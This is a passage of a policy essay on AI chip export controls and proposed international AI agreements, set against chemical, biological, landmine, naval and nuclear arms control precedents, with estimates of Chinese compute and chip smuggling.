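Ten Pax Silica members went further on 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The US State Department's release lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (*US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, Times of Oman, 2026). Some reports listed only nine countries. *US Signs "AI Supply Chain Protection" Pact with Allies to Check China* (Park, 2026), on the Korean site iNews24, left out Singapore, for example.

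The new club treats its members as partners, including five of the ten that had been in the second tier of the Diffusion Framework. But the Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the five places that hold the main chokepoints, were missing. The Dutch, German and Swedish governments and the European Commission were expected to sign within the week, according to Phoenix News's *US and Nine Countries Sign AI Supply Chain Security Declaration* (2026), a Chinese report that drew on the Financial Times. Some EU members worried that the American rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology.

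The declaration's full title is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Its signatories agreed on two kinds of assets to protect, sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes goods, software, knowledge and production equipment that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes assets such as ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories called protecting these assets "a shared endeavour" and agreed that governments should enforce their own protective rules more strongly.

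They also proposed five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of advanced AI across the economy
- cooperation along the supply chain
- secure hubs for trade and industry
- the security and resilience of AI technology

The first two are about growth. The other three could make a denial club more effective, for instance by helping customs officers in different countries look for the same diverted goods. None of them can stop an export. Phoenix News notes that the ten states have neither a common control list nor a binding system of limits on exports to China, so each still decides under its own law. The declaration gives the states a shared description of what to protect, which they would need before agreeing on a list.

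Money and enforcement are uncertain too. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it, if any, Congress had approved. The department also offered up to $50 million for a cargo verification system, beginning in Panama, that would compare shipping records and customs declarations to find suspicious shipments. The system could help catch smuggled chips, but by mid-November the department had not publicly named anyone to build it.

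Much of Pax Silica is a defence against China's own chokepoints. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that chip-makers and many other industries need, and the members want other suppliers. Chinese officials still see an attack. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security. If a club wants to deny its rival chips while still buying the rival's minerals, it should expect the rival to withhold those minerals, so members may need to diversify their supply before adopting any stricter policy.

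### A treaty with conditions of entry

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would turn the export controls into a treaty that states could join by meeting published conditions. It borrows from Article III of the NPT, which ties nuclear exports to safeguards. Members could export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safety and security standards. A state would qualify by regulating its own frontier AI developers to those standards and keeping track of its chips. If it failed, it could try again later.

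The agency does not exist, but Belfield thinks it might grow out of the network of AI safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024, and that China would probably not be a member at first. The controls would cover very little of the chip trade, since the most advanced AI chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

Belfield would build the system in four phases. The first is a registry that gives each advanced chip an identity and records its owner. Reports from only six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second phase adds a chain of custody. The last registered holder would be responsible for a chip that turned up where it should not be, and random audits would make it risky to falsify the records. Auditors would need to check only a sample of chips, because diverting enough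 for a large training run would probably show up in it.

In the third phase, members would require security features in the chips themselves. One of these would check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. A chip diverted from Europe to China would answer at least 80 milliseconds late, because the signal would travel an extra 8,000 km each way and covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. That delay is much longer, and so easier to detect, than the few microseconds Belfield gives. Other features could limit how many chips a buyer can connect into one cluster, or make a chip stop working unless it keeps receiving a signed permission. Members would not withhold chips from states that had not joined the agency until the fourth phase.

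| | Pax Silica | Secure Chips Agreement (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of entry | Agreement among the partners | Compliance with safety and security standards |
| What members owe | Cooperation they "intend" or "seek" | No large exports of advanced chips to states outside the standards |
| Who checks | Nobody | An international AI agency |
| China | Unnamed, and outside | Outside at first, but able to qualify |

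The existing controls single out China, whereas the agreement would exclude any state that had not met its requirements. That makes the scheme easier to defend to outsiders and gives members a reason to regulate their own companies. Belfield concedes that states may still find it unfair or arrogant, as many find the NPT, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent having to prove themselves. But China would have to admit inspectors into its most valuable data centres, relying on assurances from a group of American allies, and it is hard to see why it would agree unless it had already fallen far behind.

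The proposal also depends on computing power remaining the main driver of progress in AI. Belfield says the case would be much weaker if developers found ways to train frontier models with far fewer chips, or with chips spread over many small sites.

### Whether a lead buys caution or speeds up the race

Critics argue that a club of allies would make the race its members want to win faster and more dangerous. In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), a reply to Amodei's essay, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that developers are closer to building AI as capable as people than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, nobody can win the race, because whoever finishes first will lose control of the AI they built. A rival that sees the coalition seeking permanent superiority also has a strong reason to speed up its own work or to sabotage the leading project, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect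 rivals to do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of an AI race that helps to separate the two sides' claims. Each team chooses a level of safety, $s$, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down by $s$, and if it wins, it avoids disaster with probability $s$. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures how hostile the teams are to each other.

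Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, so winning is worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as

$s - \Delta \le s(1 - e)$, which means $s \le \Delta / e$

The leader can choose more safety when its lead is large and less when hostility is high. In an example with invented figures, a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.5 allow a safety level of 0.6. If chip controls widen the lead to 0.4 and change nothing else, safety rises to 0.8, as supporters of an entente predict. But if the controls also raise hostility to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5, below where it started. Nobody can measure hostility on such a scale, but the case for an allied club still requires the lead to grow proportionally more than hostility does.

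Supporters can answer that China would race anyway. Beijing created a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls, so the embargo alone does not explain China's hostility and ambition. Belfield adds that the controls already exist and have support from both American parties, and that a treaty with conditions would at least offer China a way to get them relaxed. This is a good argument for Belfield's version of the club but a weaker one for Pax Silica, which offers China no such route.

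The model also assumes that a leader with room for caution will use it. Several American companies are racing one another inside the coalition, and the gap between them is far smaller than the lead over China that the controls are meant to create. Amodei answered in 2026 that democracies could restrain their own companies with common laws and industry standards once the autocracies were safely behind. But the signatories of the June statement promised to keep that kind of regulation light.

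## The case for rules that bind every state

Both kinds of club leave their own members largely free to keep building, while universal arms control would limit them as well. Its supporters argue that equal limits are easier to defend as fair. A government that gives up a weapon can tell its voters that its rivals have given it up too. Most members of the NPT, by contrast, are still waiting for the nuclear powers to keep the promise of disarmament in Article VI.

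Equal limits also leave no privileged states for others to imitate. When five great powers keep a weapon and call it essential to their security, they suggest to every government that feels insecure that it needs the weapon too. No government says this about nerve gas, and those that use it deny doing so. Finally, equal limits apply to dangers that the leading states create themselves, such as an accident with a weapon they already have. In a message quoted in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said of nuclear weapons that "total elimination is the only guarantee they will never be used again".

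Rules that bind every state are hard to establish because the states with the most to give up have to agree to them. Four existing treaties each apply the same ban to all their members, but they differ in whether the great powers joined and whether anyone checks compliance.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence for equal limits. It entered into force in 1997, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watched. They declared about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses.

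A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice. The OPCW's executive council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote, so a single powerful ally cannot protect a suspect, as a permanent member can with its veto in the Security Council. But no government asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and the accused may demand an inspection in return.

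In Syria, inspectors found cheating but other governments could not stop it. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, and Russia helped arrange for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention instead. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy, but it kept some back. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the government, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. OPCW members later suspended Syria's voting rights, but this did not make it give up its remaining chemical weapons.

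The search resumed in earnest only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work in Syria since 2014. Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, a report for the Syrian state news agency, describes the weapons left by the old government as previously undeclared. Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, recounts that the same news agency announced in November the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification. As in Iraq, the problem was the weapons the government had not declared, but Syria still lost most of its chemical weapons under the convention.

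The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has nearly as many members but no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it while setting up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, called Biopreparat, to develop the banned weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. They could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

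Members spent six years negotiating an inspection protocol. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and might still expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies.

### Landmines and nuclear weapons

The sponsors of the Mine Ban Treaty went ahead without the great powers. In the mid-1990s, talks on mines under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only modest limits because every state had a veto. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to return to Ottawa in 14 months to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 of them did. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. For years, even the main holdouts largely avoided using mines.

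The Mine Ban Treaty has no inspectorate. Members report on themselves, and campaigners publish an annual survey, the Landmine Monitor. This works better for mines than it would for biological weapons, because people eventually find minefields, often when someone is injured.

Russia's absence from the Mine Ban Treaty became a serious problem after Russia invaded Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, and Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine cannot leave during the war, because a state at war when its notice expires remains bound until the war ends. It has declared a "suspension", which the treaty does not allow, and the Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine has used mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The treaty still binds 162 countries,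 and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga recently joined. But Tonga's joining does little to make up for Finland's departure, because a ban matters most when it binds states that might use the weapon.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has the same problem in a more extreme form. It entered into force in 2021 and has 75 parties, with another 25 states that have signed but not ratified, according to the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*). None of these states has nuclear weapons. The parties had already renounced the bomb under the NPT, so the new treaty asked fairly little of them. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to destroy its arsenal under international verification, but in September 2026 the parties were still discussing who would verify this and how.

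The nuclear ban treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, and agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. In the declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Six months earlier, the NPT's members had failed to agree on any text. Agreement was easier for the ban treaty's members, however, because the governments that rely on nuclear deterrence had not joined it.

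| | Members | Verification | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193, including the United States, Russia and China | OPCW inspectors | About 72,000 tonnes destroyed; Syria hid and used some |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190, including the same three | None | A large secret Soviet programme |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 162, without those three | Members' own reports | Over 55 million mines destroyed; five states have left |
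| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 75, none of them nuclear-armed | IAEA safeguards; no system yet for destroying arsenals | No arsenal reduced |

Of the four cases, only the Chemical Weapons Convention both binds the great powers to its ban and has inspectors, and it has done the most to disarm them. Four cases are too few to prove that this combination is the reason, especially since many generals had come to regard chemical weapons as unreliable.

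### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments are now disputing whether to have equal rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same one that failed on mines. It has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, and held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led a push to start negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes them as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

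Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the final night. The majority first gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" that might not be binding. At about two in the morning, the text still included negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all three terms, and by half past three the wording was only that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding.

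The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. That overstates the progress, since the United States or Russia can still veto a binding text once it is drafted. By Bessent's account, the United States had just agreed on a loose norm on military AI with China, but it would not begin negotiating a binding rule with all states.

Supporters could leave the forum and write their own treaty, as Axworthy did. They would probably finish sooner, but without some of the states best able to build the weapons.

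### Why such agreements are rare

An arms race is expensive and may leave both sides about as secure as when they began, so rivals ought to agree on limits more often than they do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman, who also developed the collusion theory of the NPT, argue that agreements are rare because rivals will not trust a limit without inspection, but what inspectors learn may also help an enemy attack.

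In a simplified version of the argument, $d$ is the least inspection that would catch cheating in time, and $s$ is the most inspection that a state can accept without endangering itself. A deal is possible only if

$d \le s$

When $d$ is greater than $s$, any inspection strict enough to be useful is too dangerous to allow, so the deal can fail even if neither government plans to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The need to protect Saddam Hussein could explain why Iraq kept obstructing UN inspectors even after destroying most of its banned weapons in the 1990s. American intelligence used the inspectors' access to eavesdrop on his security services, and in December 1998 the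 United States and Britain bombed the country. Iran likewise worries that inspection records might guide an air raid.

This problem is worse for some technologies than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely they are integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely, which raises $d$. If the technology is widespread, an inspector checking one activity will see many others, which lowers $s$. Limits are therefore hardest to agree on when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike.

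A long-range missile in a silo has no civilian equivalent, and a satellite can count silos without revealing how the missiles work. Biotechnology is harder to inspect, because a fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and fermenters are common in industry. The United States objected to the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 for similar reasons: its inspections were too weak to catch a determined cheat and too intrusive for the companies and laboratories that would have to host them.

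AI resembles biotechnology more than missiles. The same chips can train a translation system or a tool for cyberattacks, and a single data centre may hold company secrets, medical records and military work. But the design of an inspection can change the result. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "managed access", in which a host may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers as long as it addresses the inspectors' concern another way. That raises $s$ without much loss of detection. AI inspectors would need something similar, such as a way to learn how much computing a customer had used without seeing what it was for.

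### What great powers have given up

Even perfect inspection would not make a state give up a weapon it thinks it needs. This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues emphasize substitutes. They found no clear case of great powers giving up a powerful weapon without one. The bans on chemical and biological weapons fit this finding, because the great powers that accepted them had nuclear weapons. A 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people also fits, since armies had other ways to disable a soldier.

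The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a harder case. Battleships were the most powerful weapons of their day, and nothing could yet replace them. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy nevertheless agreed to scrap dozens of large warships, which the treaty listed by name, and to stop building new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions. The treaty also restrained development by limiting future battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreigners can watch, so the treaty needed no inspectors and $d$, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, was very low.

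The Washington Naval Treaty shows that great powers will sometimes limit a weapon they cannot replace. It is much weaker evidence for equal limits, because its own limits were unequal. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The powers reduced their fleets but did not abolish them, and they roughly preserved the existing order of strength. Competition soon moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Many Japanese officers resented their lower ratio, and Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. It then built the Yamato, which was nearly twice the treaty's size limit for a single battleship.

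### International ownership

Another way to avoid the inspection problem is to take the dangerous technology out of national control. American officials proposed this in 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb. A committee headed by Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, asked a board led by David Lilienthal, a public power official, for a plan. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

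The Acheson–Lilienthal report assumed that inspection alone would fail. A country that wanted reactors would mine the same uranium and build many of the same plants as one that wanted bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at intentions. The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Governments could have only safer facilities, and only under licence.

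An inspector who found a secret uranium mine would then not need to ask what it was for, because running it at all would break the rules. Lawful and unlawful work looked the same from the technology alone, but inspectors could tell them apart by ownership. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and would still have their own.

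President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN in June 1946. Baruch added a provision that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage, once the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order: states would first ban and destroy the weapons, then discuss controls, with the veto intact. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from going any further.

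Each government had a sound reason to refuse the other's order of steps, though historians disagree about how seriously either took the talks. Under Baruch's version, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs that could destroy them. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed with no assurance that the Soviet Union was not secretly building a bomb. The Soviet Union was in fact building one, and tested it in August 1949.

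### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed design for universal limits on AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of the agreement with commentary. Companies could keep their data centres and continue running most existing models, but no country could train larger ones. The limits are measured in computing operations used for training and in numbers of Nvidia H100 chips.

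| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to $10^{22}$ operations | Free |
| Training with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ operations | Only with approval and monitoring, using methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than $10^{24}$ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model with more than $10^{23}$ operations | Banned |
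| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared site under monitoring |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum.

The ceiling on clusters, which would have cost about $500,000 to reach in 2025, supports the ceiling on training. An H100 can do about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If 16 of them run at half that speed, a training run at the banned level takes

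$10^{24} / (16 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5) \approx 6.3 \times 10^7$ seconds

or two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored level in about a week but would need great patience to reach the banned one.

Better algorithms would soon undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that now takes $10^{24}$ operations would take about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$, which the same 16 chips could do in nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips, including teaching and publication. This is its most intrusive part, since governments would question scientists about their work.

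Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100 chips, but might struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100. They would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, and concede that other members might see this as unfair. The draft assumes that existing models are safe to run, which Scher and colleagues judged to be true of the models of August 2025. That assumption fails for any model that can do much of the work of building a successor, because inspectors would then have to watch how people use models as well as how they train them.

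The draft's limits on training apply to everyone, but it starts from a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two countries would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. A Brazilian laboratory planning a medium-sized training run would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, while Brazil would have no vote on a run in California. Unlike the NPT, the draft would require its privileged members to give up the technology too, but it would put them in charge of enforcement.

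The draft would also normally allow sales of AI chips between members, but apply a "presumption of denial" to sales to anyone else. Selling chip-making equipment, even to a member, would require the council's unanimous consent, because a country might join, build up an industry and then leave. Scher and colleagues cite non-proliferation precedents, including the NPT, CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the American chip controls. If a state outside the treaty still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project.

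Scher and colleagues borrow these tools because a ban on superintelligence cannot work with many holdouts. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. The mine ban could do a great deal of good for 25 years without Russia, but a ban on superintelligence would fail as soon as anyone outside it built one. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI by joining.

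## Can a general-purpose technology be kept from outsiders?

Every plan so far assumes that its members can withhold something outsiders need. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would deny chips to countries that don't join. If outsiders can get powerful AI anyway, members lose sales and gain little, and it hardly matters which states belong.

### The sceptics' case

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) makes the fullest argument that outsiders will get the technology anyway. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, think AI differs from nuclear technology in how general it is, what it is made from and how its value grows.

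Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in relations between states is the bomb. AI, by contrast, has uses in almost every industry, and even armed forces will probably use it more to support decisions than to fire weapons. A club that tried to keep AI from a country's military would therefore also keep it from that country's hospitals and banks.

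A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few can supply. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. In AI, the nearest equivalent to nuclear material is computing power. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a handful of companies dominate the making of advanced chips, but they expect China to catch up eventually and note that smugglers already evade chip controls. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The trained model is software, which its owner usually wants to sell as widely as possible.

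A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb transforms its position. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, in that its value depends on how well it performs. A country with a model slightly behind the best one gets most of the benefit. If free models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, there is no small set of machines or companies left to control. Horowitz and Kahn allow one possible exception, a superintelligence that gives its creator a lasting advantage, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

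They conclude that export controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot stop it. They would rather govern AI through bodies that already set rules for its uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the UN agencies for civil aviation and telecommunications. The FDA, for example, would review a model that reads X-rays as it does any other medical device.

Bodies like these have power only over people who want their approval. A country whose airlines ignore aviation standards may find foreign airports closed to them, but a gang using an AI model for hacking doesn't need anyone's approval. Sector rules can therefore handle most uses of AI without doing much about the uses that non-proliferation is meant to prevent. Horowitz and Kahn partly avoid this problem by doubting the danger. In June 2025 they were unsure whether AI would help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction.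 People still argue about that, but in 2026 models became able to break into computer systems by themselves.

### The reply from those who would control chips

Supporters of chip controls can accept much of this. Belfield's proposed agreement would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and leave nearly all uses of AI alone, so it does not depend on AI being a single-purpose technology. A hospital can run its X-ray model on a few ordinary processors, while only those training or running the largest models need tens of thousands of the newest ones.

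Supporters of controls can also argue that fissile material was never as naturally scarce as the sceptics suggest. Uranium ore is common. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch enrichment project, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Governments made fissile material hard to get by monitoring plants and restricting exports. Many of the steps in making AI chips are each performed by only one to three manufacturers, far fewer than governments had to restrain to control fissile material.

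Even if a technology's value rises gradually, a small improvement can cross a dangerous threshold. An AI model that narrowly fails to break into a bank is only a nuisance, but a slightly better model could get in and empty the accounts.

These replies do not address substitutes. In eighty years nobody has found a way to make a nuclear explosive without fissile material, but a developer who cannot buy the best chips can use more chips of a lower grade, run them for longer, or find an algorithm that needs fewer chips.

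### Four things a club could withhold

| | Suppliers | Copying and hiding | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Four large commercial enrichers; roughly a dozen countries able to enrich | A bomb's worth is small enough to hide, but the plants that make it are not | None since 1945 |
| Most advanced chip-making machines | One, ASML | About 180 tonnes and over 100,000 parts; very hard to copy or smuggle | Older machines now, for less advanced chips; a Chinese equivalent perhaps by 2028–2030 |
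| Advanced AI chips | One main manufacturer, TSMC, and one dominant designer, Nvidia | Hard to copy; easy to smuggle singly, hard to hide in bulk | Huawei's chips now, in limited numbers |
| Trained models | Several companies in the United States and China | If open-weight, anyone can copy them within hours; if closed, the owner can cut users off | A similar model after some months |

China is trying to replace ASML's machines, which take many years to develop. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. In the meantime, Chinese plants use older Dutch machines. They used these to make the 7-nanometre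 processor in a phone that Huawei launched in August 2023, less than a year after the American controls began.

A trained model is at the other extreme. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, the file would take an hour and a half to arrive:

$671 \times 8 / 1 \approx 5{,}400$ seconds

A club's control weakens at each step from lithography machines to chips to AI models, while each step brings an outsider closer to what it wants. A club can guard the machines well, but this takes years to affect the models that rivals release. Shutting off access to a closed model can be done in an afternoon, though the effect lasts only until someone publishes an equivalent.

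### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers take to China. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, used largely press reports to estimate that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Prosecutors have better evidence, but only about the smugglers they catch. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, or a little over 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

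A Chinese company can rent chips in another country, so it may not need to smuggle any. The American rule of November 2026 against such rentals also imposes licence requirements on five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a scheme to identify customers, the American government cannot know how China uses computing power or evades the existing rules.

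Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, is easier to measure. Analysts compare chips by dividing each one's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, which gives its value in "H100-equivalents". Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, value Huawei's Ascend 910C at 0.76 on this scale and Nvidia's newer B200 at about 2.5. They cite sales estimates of 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, which comes to

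$907{,}000 \times 0.76 \approx 690{,}000$ H100-equivalents

If the middle estimate for smuggling is right, and most of the smuggled chips were as good as an H100, smugglers brought in about a fifth of that amount in 2024 alone, which is too much to dismiss as leakage.

Peak speed also overstates how useful Huawei's chips are in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. But developers can still use Chinese chips, which already run some popular models and have begun to train others, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

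Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each chip is less powerful. They think export controls restrict the main ways Huawei could grow. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory that year, its computing output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

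The best measure of what the controls withhold from China is what it would buy without them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a 2026 sale of three million H200s, an improved version of the H100. Such a sale would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Washington has since licensed some chip sales to China, so China's shortfall depends partly on American policy.

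Other countries cannot yet turn to Huawei instead. In September 2026 the company shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded what it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). This may be the most encouraging fact for a club of suppliers, because a cartel usually fails when an outsider starts selling.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

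Cottier and Bye also compared the two countries' largest sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China. They bought satellite images of it and counted the cooling units on the roofs, since almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the cooling has to remove. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. In some images the cooling fans had coloured ghosts around them, which meant they were turning and the building was in use.

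To work out which chips were inside, they assumed that chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them. They then used the sales estimates to calculate that the three working buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older Ascend 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee.

The 90% confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, which gives a share of about 3% to 12%. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a fourth building will open in December, raising the site to 104,000, and that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

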